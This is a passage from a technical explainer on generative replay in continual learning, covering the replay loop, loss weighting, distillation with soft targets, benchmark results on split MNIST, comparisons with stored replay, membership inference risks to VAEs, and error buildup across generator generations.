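
### The algorithm

1. Train the main model and the generator on the real data of the first task. The main model learns from inputs and labels, the generator from inputs alone.
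2. When the task ends, save a frozen copy of each model.
3. When the next task begins, draw inputs from the frozen generator. With a VAE, this means drawing latent codes from the prior and decoding them.
4. Run each generated input through the frozen main model and use its output as the label.
5. Train the main model on the new task's real examples together with the generated, labelled ones.
6. Train the generator on the same mixture of inputs, without the labels.
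7. Replace the frozen copies with copies of the newly trained models, discard the task's real data and return to step 3.

Steps 5 and 6 are independent, so they can run in either order. The loop needs only the latest copies, because a generator that has finished task 4 can also produce examples of tasks 1 to 3. Storage is therefore the same after the fiftieth task as after the second.

The copies must stay frozen throughout a round. If the network in training labeled the replayed images, the labels would always match its current predictions, and replay would do little or nothing to preserve what it had learned earlier. Van de Ven and colleagues (2020) note that all the replayed samples could instead be generated before the round starts. On split MNIST, with 2,000 training steps per task and 128 replayed images per step, this would mean storing 256,000 images to avoid repeats, more than four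 times the size of MNIST's training set.

Old knowledge reaches the new main model only as pairs of inputs and outputs, so the new network can have a different structure from the old one, as Shin and colleagues observe. EWC does not allow this, because its penalty applies to individual weights. Most implementations still continue from the old weights, which helps because a network that can already do the old tasks needs less replay to keep doing them.

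### Balancing old tasks against the new one

For task $i$, Shin and colleagues train the main model by minimising

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta_i) = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),\,y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[L(S(x';\theta_i),\,S(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big].$$

$D_i$ is the data of the current task, $G_{i-1}$ is the frozen generator, and $S(x;\theta)$ is the main model's output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$. The first part is the usual loss on real examples. The second part compares the new model's outputs on generated inputs with the old model's. The mixing ratio $r$ lies between 0 and 1. Shin and colleagues do not fix its value and say only that it depends on how important the new task is compared with the older ones.

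Van de Ven and Tolias set $r$ to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tasks so far, including the current one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

In the fifth and last task of split MNIST, the network learns the digits 8 and 9. Each training step uses 128 real images of 8s and 9s and 128 generated images of earlier digits, with 32 for each of the four earlier tasks, or 16 for each digit from 0 to 7. The total loss adds the average loss on the real images, weighted by 0.2, to the average loss on the generated images, weighted by 0.8. One generated image therefore counts four times as much as one real image. Each earlier task supplies a quarter of the generated images, so its weight is 0.2, the same as the new task's.

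| Task in training | Replayed images per earlier task | Weight on real data | Weight on replayed data | Weight of one replayed image relative to one real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 4 | about 43 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 |

The number of images per step does not grow with the number of tasks. By the tenth task of permuted MNIST, about 14 replayed images represent each earlier task, and each replayed image counts nine times as much as a real one.

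The figure of 32 is an average, because a VAE with a standard normal prior can't be told to generate a particular digit, so the contents of each batch vary. The proportions can hold up over many rounds because the generator's own loss uses the same weights. Task 3, for example, makes up one third of the mixture in round 3. If the generator reproduces its training mixture faithfully, round 4 preserves three quarters of that share and round 5 preserves four fifths of what remains, which leaves $\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{4}{5} = \frac{1}{5}$. The same cancellation gives every task a share of $1/N$.

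If $r$ instead stayed fixed at one half, each round would halve the share of every earlier task. After five rounds, half of the generator's samples would come from task 5, a quarter from task 4, an eighth from task 3 and a sixteenth each from tasks 2 and 1.

Van de Ven and Tolias chose their weights partly to avoid having to tune them. Researchers usually tune such settings by trying several values and checking the results on all the tasks, which breaks the rule that a network trains on each task only once and in order. The $1/N$ schedule is not the best choice everywhere. In initial experiments for their 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues found signs that a smaller weight on replay would improve several replay methods on split CIFAR-100 but worsen results on split MNIST.

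### Hard labels and soft targets

The old main model can label a generated image in two ways. A hard label names only the class that the model considers most likely. The alternative is the kind of soft targets that LwF uses, with a probability for every class. For each class $c$, the network computes a score $z_c$, known as a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation first divides the scores by a number $T$, called the temperature:

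$$p^{T}(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature makes them more even. Van de Ven and Tolias use $T = 2$, which is a typical value. Suppose the frozen network gives a blurred image a score of 5 for the digit 7, a score of 4 for the digit 1 and a score of 1 for the digit 2, and ignore the other digits. The ordinary probabilities are 72, 27 and 1 per cent. At $T = 2$ they become 57, 35 and 8 per cent. A hard label would be 7 and would lose the information that the image could easily be a 1.

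The new model learns to match these probabilities by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}} = -T^2 \sum_c \tilde{y}_c \log p^{T}_{\theta}(c \mid x),$$

where $\tilde{y}_c$ is the old model's softened probability for class $c$. The new model uses the same temperature during training and goes back to $T = 1$ for testing. The factor $T^2$ keeps this loss comparable in strength to the ordinary loss on real images. Without it, the gradient for each score would be the difference between the two softened probabilities divided by $T$. That difference itself shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, so the whole gradient would shrink as $1/T^2$.

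In class-incremental learning, the old model can choose only among the classes it has learned, so during task 5 Van de Ven and Tolias compute soft targets over the digits 0 to 7 and add zeros for 8 and 9. The replayed images therefore train the network not to label old digits as 8 or 9, and the real images train it not to label an 8 or 9 as an old digit. Using both gives the network comparisons between digits from different tasks, which are missing when it trains on one pair of digits at a time.

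In task-incremental learning, generated images have no task identity, so the 2022 implementation labels each image separately for every earlier task and averages the resulting losses.

Soft targets improved generative replay in every experiment that van de Ven and Tolias ran. On class-incremental split MNIST the score rose from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent, a difference too small to be sure of given the uncertainty in the two averages. On class-incremental permuted MNIST it rose from 92.2 to 96.4 per cent, which cut the error rate by more than half. The generated images on permuted MNIST were visibly poor by the later tasks, and van de Ven and Tolias suspect that soft targets help most when the images are poor. Van de Ven and colleagues argued in 2020 that a hard label can do harm when an image lies between two classes, because it trains the network to assign the image entirely to one of them. *Teaching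 AI to Remember* (2025), a re-examination of their method, gives the same reason.

### Merging the generator into the main model

Training a separate generator takes time. In the 2018 experiments, generative replay took roughly twice as long as SI, which needs no generator. Van de Ven and Tolias reduced the training time with replay-through-feedback, which combines the main model and the VAE in one network.

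The split MNIST classifier passes an image's 784 pixels through two layers of 400 units to an output layer with one unit per digit. The VAE's encoder also has two layers of 400 units, but it outputs the means and standard deviations of 100 latent dimensions. Replay-through-feedback keeps a single copy of these two layers and connects the second to both outputs. The decoder maps the latent code back to pixels. To classify a new image, the network uses only the encoder and the classification output.

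In each training step, the shared layers process an image once, and the network computes class probabilities and a latent code from the result. The decoder then rebuilds the image from the code. For a real image, the loss is the classification loss plus the VAE loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}$$

For a replayed image, the distillation loss takes the place of the classification loss:

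$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}$$

The weights $1/N$ and $1 - 1/N$ then combine the two as before. Van de Ven and Tolias added the classification and VAE losses without a relative weight, again to avoid having to tune it, though they expected tuning to improve the results.

The merged network nearly halved training time in most of their experiments. It also needs fewer weights than a separate classifier and VAE. Ignoring bias terms, the classifier for split MNIST has about 478,000 weights, the separate VAE about 1,067,000, and the merged network about 1,071,000. The merged network therefore adds some 594,000 weights to the classifier, a little over half of what a separate VAE adds. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) also puts the merged model's overhead at only half that of replay with a separate generator.

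The merged model scored slightly higher than two separate models with soft targets in all three settings of split MNIST, and slightly lower, by at most 0.3 points, in all three settings of permuted MNIST. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that learning to rebuild images may make the classifier more robust. But the shared layers must serve two purposes at once, which could explain the slightly lower scores on permuted MNIST. In their 2020 study of a larger set of modifications, van de Ven and colleagues found that the merger was the only one whose removal did not substantially reduce accuracy. They value it mainly for its efficiency.

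### Results on handwritten digits

Before their main experiments, Shin and colleagues tested whether knowledge survives being passed from one classifier and generator to the next pair. They trained the first pair on all ten digits of MNIST, then trained a new pair from scratch using only what the first pair produced. They repeated this until they had five classifiers, whose accuracies on real test images were, in order, 98.81, 98.64, 98.58, 98.53 and 98.56 per cent.

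The last classifier made 144 errors on the 10,000 test images and the first made 119, a small loss that mostly occurred in the first handover. The authors nevertheless concluded that the models pass on knowledge without losing information. The test was also easy, because every generator in the chain learned the same ten digits and didn't have to learn a new task alongside them. The generator was a GAN trained with WGAN-GP, a more stable variant of the method, so the result doesn't guarantee that a VAE, whose samples are blurrier, would preserve the digits through as many rounds of copying.

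Shin and colleagues also trained a classifier on two digits at a time. They compared replay of generated images with replay of real old images. The old classifier labelled both, so any difference in results came from the images. Generated replay came close to real replay. Random noise labelled in the same way failed, as it had on permuted MNIST, even though it restored the balance between old and new labels. The network evidently needs recognisable inputs from the old classes as well as a fair share of old labels. In another experiment, the classifier moved from MNIST to photographs of house numbers, and it did no worse with generated images than with real ones.

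In 2018, van de Ven and Tolias ran experiments with a VAE that allow a more exact comparison between methods. They trained a classifier of the same size for 2,000 steps per task with every method. They ran each experiment 20 times with different random seeds and averaged the final test accuracy over all five tasks. The class-incremental results on split MNIST were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard error |
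|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.9 | 0.02 |
| EWC | 19.9 | 0.02 |
| SI | 20.0 | 0.08 |
| LwF | 24.2 | 0.51 |
| Generative replay, hard labels | 91.2 | 0.33 |
| Generative replay, soft targets | 91.8 | 0.27 |
| Replay-through-feedback | 92.6 | 0.21 |
| Joint training on all data so far | 97.9 | 0.04 |

By far the largest difference in the table is between the methods that use generated data and those that don't. The merged model is clearly ahead of replay with hard labels, but its lead over replay with soft targets is only about twice the uncertainty in that difference. All the replay methods remain well short of joint training. The merged model makes 7.4 errors per 100 images and joint training makes 2.1, so even on handwritten digits generative replay more than triples the error rate. The quality of the VAE's samples is probably a large part of the reason, since Shin and colleagues came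 close to the results of real replay with a GAN, though the two studies differ in other ways too.

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, explain why EWC had done so badly in their task-incremental test. Telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients are almost zero by the end of each task. EWC uses these gradients to estimate how important each weight is, so its estimates are tiny and have an effect only when multiplied by a very large number. After searching a much wider range of penalty strengths, they chose values several orders of magnitude larger than usual, and EWC's score reached 98.6 per cent.

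The class-incremental score did not improve, so the 2018 paper's main finding still holds after the correction. The authors had also given EWC an advantage in the search by choosing its penalty based on accuracy on the test images of all tasks.

Later runs have produced similar replay scores. Replay with hard labels reached 90.8 per cent in 2019 and 90.4 per cent in the 2022 comparison, which also assigned the digits to tasks at random in each run and changed the VAE's reconstruction term to squared error. In the same comparison, a version that combined soft targets and the merged network with two further changes to the generator, which let it produce chosen classes, reached 94.4 per cent.

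How well the loop works outside MNIST depends heavily on the generator. Wang, Subakan and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning of New Sound Classes Using Generative Replay*, trained a classifier on ten kinds of sound, such as rain, a rooster and a crying baby, two at a time, and changed only the generator. With a VAE, the classifier did worse than one that replayed a stored 5 per cent of the old data. With an ordinary autoencoder and a mixture of normal distributions fitted to its codes afterwards, it did about as well as one that replayed a stored 20 per cent, although the generator took up less space than 4 per cent of the data. The VAE had smoothed away the changes over time that distinguish one sound from another. Part of the gain may also come from a better match between the codes and the distribution they are drawn from, as in the image experiments with fitted priors.

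### What versions from 2025 and 2026 change

Recent implementations mostly keep the basic loop but change the generator, the balance between old and new data, or how they choose replayed samples.

Nalagatla and Grandhe use the 2017 loop with half real and half generated samples in each batch, and they report that accuracy was highest at this ratio. Their main change is replacing the VAE with a predictive coding network, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and the weights change according to local prediction errors. The predictive coding network reached 94.2 per cent on split MNIST, against 89.1 per cent for their VAE. They do not state whether the network knew the task at test time, so these scores cannot be compared with the 2018 ones. If they also trained the generators on the half-and-half mixture, the earliest tasks would have made up a shrinking share of the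 replayed data, as in the calculation above, and part of the difference between the two generators might come from how well each handled this.

Several other systems avoid retraining the whole generator on its own samples. The algorithm in *Deep Generative Continual Learning using Functional LoRA* (2025) trains all of the generator's weights on the first task only. For each later class, it trains a small set of additional weights on that class's real images and leaves those for earlier classes unchanged, so the generator needs no replay for its own training.

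Step 4 of the loop is also unnecessary, since each set of additional weights belongs to a known class and the generated images come with their labels. After each task, the algorithm trains a new classifier from scratch on generated data alone, with every class equally represented. The drawbacks are that the generator grows with each class and the classifier does not reuse its old weights. The classifier also never trains on real images from any task after the first, so the generator's flaws affect even the latest classes.

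*Multi-Generator Continual Learning for Robust Delay Prediction in 6G* (2025) uses several generators. After the main model learns a new task, the method selects one generator, uses its previous state to produce replayed inputs, and updates it. The others don't change, so each generator goes through fewer rounds of copying than a single generator would.

By contrast, *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025) updates a single generator across forged-face detection tasks. It replays 500 samples for each previous task, so the replayed data grows with the number of tasks. In the 2018 scheme, the batch size is fixed, so each task's share shrinks as tasks are added.

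Systems built on large pretrained models can also be more selective about what they replay. *LoRA-Loop* (2025) continually trains a vision-language model, which learns to match images with text, and generates its replay images with a pretrained diffusion model. It generates more candidates than it needs for each class and keeps only those the previous vision-language model is most confident about. This filter, added between steps 4 and 5, should remove many of the garbled images that the original loop would label and use. It could also remove unusual but valid examples, because the previous model is least confident about those.

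Some of the newest work uses the VAE differently. *Trajectory Replay* (2026) includes in its comparisons a form of generative replay that uses flow matching, in which a network learns to move random noise step by step until it becomes data. A pretrained VAE first compresses each 256-by-256 colour image into about 4,000 numbers, 48 times fewer than the original, and the flow-matching model learns to generate these compressed codes. The VAE stays frozen, so only the flow-matching model has to learn new tasks and rehearse old ones. During rehearsal, the frozen flow-matching model from the previous task generates a set fraction of each batch, and a single loss applies to the whole batch.

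*Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses no image generator. A frozen pretrained encoder turns images into features, and the method describes each class by a distribution over those features, built around several typical points.

All these versions still divide the data into tasks or groups of classes, which tells the algorithm when to save its copies. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (García-Santaclara, Fernández-Castro and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for problems where the answer is a number, such as forecasts for industrial machinery. The method replaces the neural generator with a set of prototypes, representative points that it adjusts as data arrives. It adds prototypes when the data contains a new pattern, so it does not need to be told that a task has ended. A decision tree groups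 examples with similar inputs and outputs, and these groups replace the class labels that the prototype method requires.

The main model then trains on new data mixed with samples made from the prototypes. An earlier version of the system, built for classification, usually did best when about half of each batch was synthetic, the same ratio that Nalagatla and Grandhe prefer. It also selected synthetic samples so that every class was equally represented in the batch, which makes a fixed ratio safer because old classes do not become underrepresented as new ones are added. In tests on tabular data, the new version forgot less than replay of stored examples did on most datasets.

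## How much replay is needed, how good it must be, and what it costs

Generative replay protects the main model with a second network that must also learn one task after another. In reviewing earlier methods, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Progress & Compress* that generating old data "shifts the catastrophic forgetting problem to the training of the generative model". They didn't test this experimentally. The objection is true but incomplete, and generating a digit is harder than classifying one. The thesis *Continual Learning* (2020) calls the generative model a serious bottleneck in both computation and accuracy, because its training is slow and often unstable.

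Generative replay moves the problem of forgetting from the main model to the generator. This gains little if the main model needs faithful copies of the old data, but if a few rough copies are enough, the generator can get a good deal worse before the main model performs worse.

### Fewer and worse samples

In 2020, van de Ven and colleagues tested how much replay is needed on split MNIST. They reduced the number of generated images accompanying each batch of 128 real ones from the usual 128 to one, and averaged the results over 20 runs. With one generated image per batch, replay remained competitive in the task-incremental setting and still beat every method without replay in the class-incremental setting. But EWC, SI and LwF all fail in the class-incremental setting, so beating them does not by itself show that one image is as good as 128.

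Cutting replay to one image per batch also leaves the average pull towards the old tasks unchanged, because the loss is still weighted by the number of tasks, not the number of images. In the fifth task, the single generated image has a weight of 0.8 and the 128 real images share the remaining 0.2, so the generated image counts 512 times as much as one real image. The pull towards the old tasks is noisier from step to step, but much of the noise cancels out over 2,000 steps. The network still trains on 2,000 generated images during the task, or about 250 for each of the eight old digits.

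Van de Ven and colleagues also shrank the generator, cutting each of the VAE's hidden layers from 400 units to 10, which left about 19,000 weights. Its samples were visibly poor, but the classifier lost only a moderate amount of accuracy.

Earlier experiments on permuted MNIST by van de Ven and Tolias also suggested that replay can work with poor samples. The first of the ten tasks used ordinary, unshuffled digits, so after six tasks about one generated image in six should have been a recognisable digit. The samples fell far short of this, yet the network did not forget the first task.

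Both papers also cite LwF, which replays images from the new task in place of old ones, as evidence that replay need not be perfect to help. In the domain-incremental version of split MNIST, LwF scored 71.0 per cent, against 57.3 for a network without protection against forgetting. But LwF fails in the class-incremental setting, which limits the argument.

### Keeping a skill and learning it afresh

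Van de Ven and colleagues thought the network's starting point explained these results, since a classifier that already recognises the old digits only has to keep that ability. To check, they reset the weights to random values before each new task, after the old networks had produced the samples for replay. The network then had to relearn every old digit from generated images alone, and a few images, or poor ones, were no longer enough for good results.

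So rough replay can help a classifier keep what it has already learned, but it is a poor way to train a new one. The description of the control is unclear about whether the generator also restarted from random weights. If it did, its samples would have become worse too, and the drop in accuracy would overstate how badly a new classifier learns from rough samples.

The control partly answers the objection about the generator. A generator that continues from its old weights has the same head start as the classifier, so it too may need only modest rehearsal. Replay allows the new main model to have a different structure from the old one, but a model with a new structure starts from random weights, without that head start, and would need many good samples. So would the classifiers in recent methods that train a new one from scratch after every task.

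Replayed images can be good enough without being realistic. In *Pseudo Rehearsal using non photo-realistic images*, Suri and Yeturu (2020) made rehearsal images without a generator network. They started with random images and kept the quarter that the trained classifier assigned most confidently to a chosen class. They altered and recombined these, then repeated the process until every image reached a set level of confidence. They then fitted normal distributions to the results and drew many more images from them, so that the set spread across the boundaries between classes.

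The images look like noise, but new networks trained only on them recognised real clothing from Fashion-MNIST with up to 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent after training on the real pictures. Unselected random images gave almost no protection against forgetting in the same study, as in earlier work on pseudo-rehearsal. Replay seems to depend on images that cover all the classes and lie where they constrain the classifier's decisions.

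Suri and Yeturu also report that networks trained on images from a GAN reached only 24 per cent accuracy, but that baseline looks unreliable. In another of their tests, a network trained on GAN images agreed with one trained on real images on 52 per cent of test pictures. If the network trained on real images was about 90 per cent accurate, the other must have been right more than 40 per cent of the time. On handwritten digits, training on GAN images worked better, with 95 per cent agreement against 84. All these networks were small, with a single hidden layer, so it is hard to say how far the result extends.

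### Why soft targets suit ambiguous samples

A weak VAE produces many images that fall between classes. Suppose the old classifier gives such an image a 55 per cent probability of being a 4 and a 45 per cent probability of being a 9. When training on the next task begins, the network is still an exact copy of the old classifier and gives the same probabilities. The gradient of the classification loss with respect to each class score is the predicted probability minus the target, so the hard label 4 gives gradients of −0.45 for the 4 and +0.45 for the 9. Training therefore pushes the network to be certain about an ambiguous image, even though it has not yet forgotten anything.

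With soft targets, the network's predictions match the targets at first, so both gradients are zero. A correction appears only when training on the new task starts to change those predictions. In class-incremental learning, there is also a small correction from the start that discourages the network from assigning old images to new classes. Soft targets therefore suit rough samples, which can help preserve the network's existing behavior.

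This may be why soft targets seem to help most when the samples are poor, but it is still a hypothesis. The 2020 tests with fewer images and smaller generators used only hard labels. They show that a classifier can tolerate poor samples without soft targets, but not whether soft targets would have reduced the loss of accuracy.

### Forgetting when replay is perfect

Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, prove that a network can forget even if it trains on all old and new data at every stage. In their model, each input has two parts. One contains the task's feature, a fixed direction multiplied by a signal strength $\alpha$ and by the label, which is +1 or −1. The other is random noise unrelated to the label. A network can fit its training examples by learning the feature, which works on new examples, or by memorising the noise in each one, which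 does not.

The useful signal for task $k$ after $m$ tasks is, in their analysis,

$$\sum_{p=1}^{m} \alpha_p^3\, A_{(p,k)},$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the signal strength of task $p$ and $A_{(p,k)}$ is the overlap between the features of tasks $p$ and $k$. The cube comes from the network's cubic activation function, and it means that a task with twice the signal strength contributes eight times as much. The amount of signal that guarantees retention rises with $m$, because every new task brings more noise to memorise. If later tasks share no features with task $k$, the sum stays where it was while the requirement grows, and the network can go from almost no errors on task $k$ to guessing.

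Continued replay can also raise accuracy to a high level on a task that the network learned badly at first, if later tasks share enough features with it. Earlier tasks matter more in some conditions, so Ding and colleagues suggest putting tasks with strong signals first.

These results weaken the claim by Shin and colleagues that a perfect generator would make replay equivalent to training on all the data together. It is uncertain how far the results apply in practice, because the proofs cover only two-class tasks with known identity, a network with one hidden layer, and very few examples relative to the size of the input, which makes memorising noise easy. Ding and colleagues confirm the results only on synthetic data. The proofs also assume that replay uses stored examples. A generator can supply new samples at every step, which would probably make the noise in them harder to memorise,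 but blurred samples might carry a weaker signal.

### Generator or stored images

The split MNIST generator's 1.07 million parameters take up 4.3 MB at four bytes each, the same as about 5,460 MNIST images at one byte per pixel. That is 546 images per digit, or 9 per cent of the training set. The standard compressed file of MNIST training images uses only about 165 bytes per image, so 4.3 MB would hold nearly 26,000 compressed images.

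In van de Ven and colleagues' 2022 comparison, the methods that store data could keep 100 images per class, so a full buffer for ten digits takes only 0.8 MB. The table lists class-incremental accuracy on split MNIST, along with sizes calculated from the published architectures, including the classifier.

| Method | Kept after training, besides any classifier | Total size | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
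| Stored replay | 100 images per digit | 2.7 MB | 88.8 |
| Generative replay, hard labels | One VAE | 6.2 MB | 90.4 |
| iCaRL | 100 images per digit | 2.7 MB | 92.5 |
| Generative classifier | One small VAE per digit | 6.0 MB | 93.8 |
| Brain-inspired replay | A VAE merged with the classifier | 4.3 MB | 94.4 |
| Joint training | All 60,000 images | 49 MB | 98.2 |

iCaRL stores examples and classifies a new image by finding the class whose stored examples have the most similar average features. Brain-inspired replay is the merged network with soft targets and two further changes to the generator.

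Basic generative replay beat stored replay by 1.6 points, but its generator is more than five times the size of the buffer. A buffer of equal size would almost certainly have closed that gap. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that such comparisons can be arbitrary, because the result depends on the number of stored images or the choice of generator. On split CIFAR-100, where the VAE fails to produce usable images, stored replay scored 37.6 per cent and basic generative replay 9.7.

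The generative classifier uses VAEs without any replay, yet it scored 3.4 points higher than basic generative replay with about as many parameters. Each digit has its own VAE, which trains only on that digit and never changes afterwards. To classify an image, the method estimates how probable the image is under each VAE and picks the digit whose VAE gives the highest estimate. It needs another VAE for every new class and has to run all of them for each test image.

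Stored replay had a larger advantage in *A Benchmark and Empirical Analysis for Replay Strategies in Continual Learning* (Yang, Feng and Chan, 2022), which split MNIST into five tasks with only 1,000 training images each. Stored replay reached 87.0 per cent accuracy in 3.05 seconds, while replay from a VAE reached 56.3 per cent in 6.75 seconds. The buffer kept all the past data, so the experiment did not test a small memory. But the entire dataset of 5,000 images would take up 3.9 MB, less than the 4.3 MB generator described above. A dataset this small also gives a generator few examples to learn from.

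A generator is easier to justify when there are many classes or a lot of data per class. At 100 MNIST-sized images per class, a buffer would reach the generator's 4.3 MB at about 55 classes and keep growing, while the generator would stay the same size. This helps only if a generator of that size can learn that many classes. A smaller generator also saves memory. The VAE with 10 hidden units per layer takes up about 80 kB, the space of roughly 100 images, or ten per digit. It reduced accuracy only moderately, so the most interesting comparison would be between a tiny generator and a tiny buffer, which neither 2022 study made.

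Replaying fewer samples saves limited time, because the generator still has to train on every real image of the new task. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest supplementing generated samples with a small or temporary store of hidden features. They add that a fair comparison should give every method the same rules about what it may store, how much and for how long.

### Whether a generator keeps data private

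When a law or contract forbids keeping the data, its size doesn't matter. Shin and colleagues presented generative replay as useful where privacy is a concern, because it retains knowledge without revisiting the real data. Verma, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification*, tested twelve methods that store no patient images and called all of them privacy-preserving for that reason. They argued that continual learning stores knowledge in the model's parameters and so needs no additional safeguards such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a trained model.

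Brain-inspired replay was the best of their methods on retinal scans, with 62.0 per cent accuracy. Joint training on all the stored scans reached 90.8 per cent, so avoiding storage lowered accuracy by 28.8 percentage points. Avoiding storage also did not guarantee privacy, because someone can learn a lot about the training records from a model's parameters.

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, tested membership inference attacks on VAEs, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a record they already have was in the training data. The test mixes equal numbers of training records and unseen ones, and the attacker has to pick out the training records. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

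Their strongest attack relies on the fact that a VAE tends to reconstruct the images it trained on more accurately than new ones. The attacker encodes a record $x$, draws $N$ latent codes from the encoder's distribution, decodes them into copies $\hat{x}_i$, and computes

$$\hat{f}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(\hat{x}_i, x),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two images. The records with the highest scores are the likeliest training records. *Assessing Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders under Membership Inference* (2022) uses 300 draws per record.

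On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, this attack identified individual training records with between 57 and 99 per cent accuracy, the low end being only a little better than guessing. When the attacker had to choose which of two whole sets of records came from the training data, accuracy was close to 100 per cent. This second test matches the situation of a regulator checking whether a company used a dataset illegally.

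The reconstruction attack requires access to the VAE itself, which generative replay stores permanently. A weaker attack needs only generated samples and counts how many fall very close to a given record. It identified individual records with at most 60 per cent accuracy, but whole sets with 72 to 100 per cent accuracy. GANs leaked less, so Hilprecht and colleagues recommend them over VAEs.

The risk also varies across records. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) measures how much more probable a model makes an image when the image is in its training data than when it is not. For a convolutional VAE on CIFAR-10, the median score was 97, but the highest was around 900. A few people's records can therefore be far more exposed than an average attack success rate suggests.

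Knowing that someone's data was used for training can be sensitive even if no one can reconstruct the old dataset from the replay generator. If a hospital trained its generator only on patients with a certain disease, showing that a person's scan was in the training data would reveal the diagnosis. A stored buffer is a greater privacy risk, since anyone who gets hold of it has the images themselves.

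Replay may also change the risk over time. Hilprecht and colleagues attacked VAEs that had trained directly on the real records. In generative replay, each new version of the generator trains directly only on the newest task's records, and on samples from the previous version in place of older records. Traces of the older records probably fade with each round, so the newest data would be the most exposed. A generator with very few units would presumably memorise less, since these attacks work best on models that have overfitted.

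Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee, which also covers anything computed from a differentially private model without going back to the records. Once a generator has trained privately on a task, later rounds of replay therefore can't reveal more about that task's records. The main model would need private training too, because it also sees the real images. The usual method adds noise during training, which tends to lower the quality of the samples, so how low that quality can go before replay stops working matters for privacy as well as for compute.

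## Errors that build up when a generator learns from its own samples

A generator trains on real images of task 1 only during task 1. The generator for task 2 learns task 1 from the first generator's samples, and the generator for task 3 learns it from the second generator's samples. After $T$ tasks, the generator has relearned task 1 from generated samples $T-1$ times and task 2 $T-2$ times, while it has learned the latest task from real images. In a run of ten tasks, it relearns the first task nine times and the average task 4.5 times.

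Any flaw in one generator's samples becomes part of the next generator's training data. Gaps between clusters of codes produce blurred mixtures, and the next VAE learns these as if they were real data. Ramapuram and colleagues also point out that a class whose codes lie far from the centre of the prior appears too rarely among the samples, so it makes up a smaller share of the data in the next round. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) argues that even the best current generative methods for continual learning do not remove the error that synthetic data introduces.

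### A chain of linear VAEs

The linear VAE shows exactly how one kind of error grows. At its best fit it reproduces a direction of variance $\lambda$ with variance $\lambda - \beta\sigma^2$, if the replayed samples are the decoder's mean outputs. A second VAE that trains on those samples takes away $\beta\sigma^2$ again. Counting the first VAE, which trains on real data, as one generation, the variance left after $n$ generations is

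$$\lambda_n = \max(\lambda - n\beta\sigma^2,\; 0).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, a direction that starts with variance 1 has half that variance after five generations and none after ten. Directions that start with less variance lose it all sooner.

| Generations | Strong direction | Medium direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real data) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
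| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each generation loses the same amount of variance, so the proportional loss is small at first and grows with each copy. Generation 1 loses 10 per cent of the variance in the strong direction, generation 9 loses half of what remains, and generation 10 loses the rest. A test over two or three tasks could easily miss the problem. The chain ends in total collapse, which Li and colleagues predict when $\beta\sigma^2$ exceeds the largest variance in the data. The largest variance in real data may be far above that threshold, but each round of copying brings the replayed data closer to it.

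If the decoder's noise is added back to each sample, the sample at $\beta = 1$ has variance $(\lambda - \sigma^2) + \sigma^2 = \lambda$, so a direction with more variance than the noise keeps all of it over any number of generations. A direction with less variance than the noise rises to $\sigma^2$ in the first generation and stays there, which makes the black corners of a digit image grainy. The variance is preserved only at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 2$ the samples lose $\sigma^2$ per generation even with the noise, and at $\beta = 0.5$ they gain $\sigma^2/2$, so the variance of the strong direction would grow from 1 to 1.5 in ten generations.

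Van de Ven and colleagues nonetheless replayed the decoder's means in their 2020 experiments, though they used a pixel-wise cross-entropy loss, which has no direct counterpart to $\sigma^2$.

This is all a derivation, not an experiment, and it assumes linear networks, normally distributed data, a fixed $\sigma^2$, unlimited samples, a perfect fit in every generation and no new data. A real network doesn't fit perfectly, which adds further errors. It also usually starts from the previous generation's weights and stops training before it reaches the optimum, which may slow the loss.

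In generative replay, new data enters with each task, and the same arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose each task has an equal share of the mixture, and a feature has variance 1 in task 1 but stays constant at its task 1 average in every later task. The first generator's samples have variance 0.9 along this feature. Mixing them half and half with task 2 data lowers the variance to 0.45, and the second generator reduces it to 0.35. After another round of mixing and training, the third generator's samples have variance 0.13, and the fourth generator drops the feature altogether. The feature disappears more than twice as fast as it would if no new data entered.

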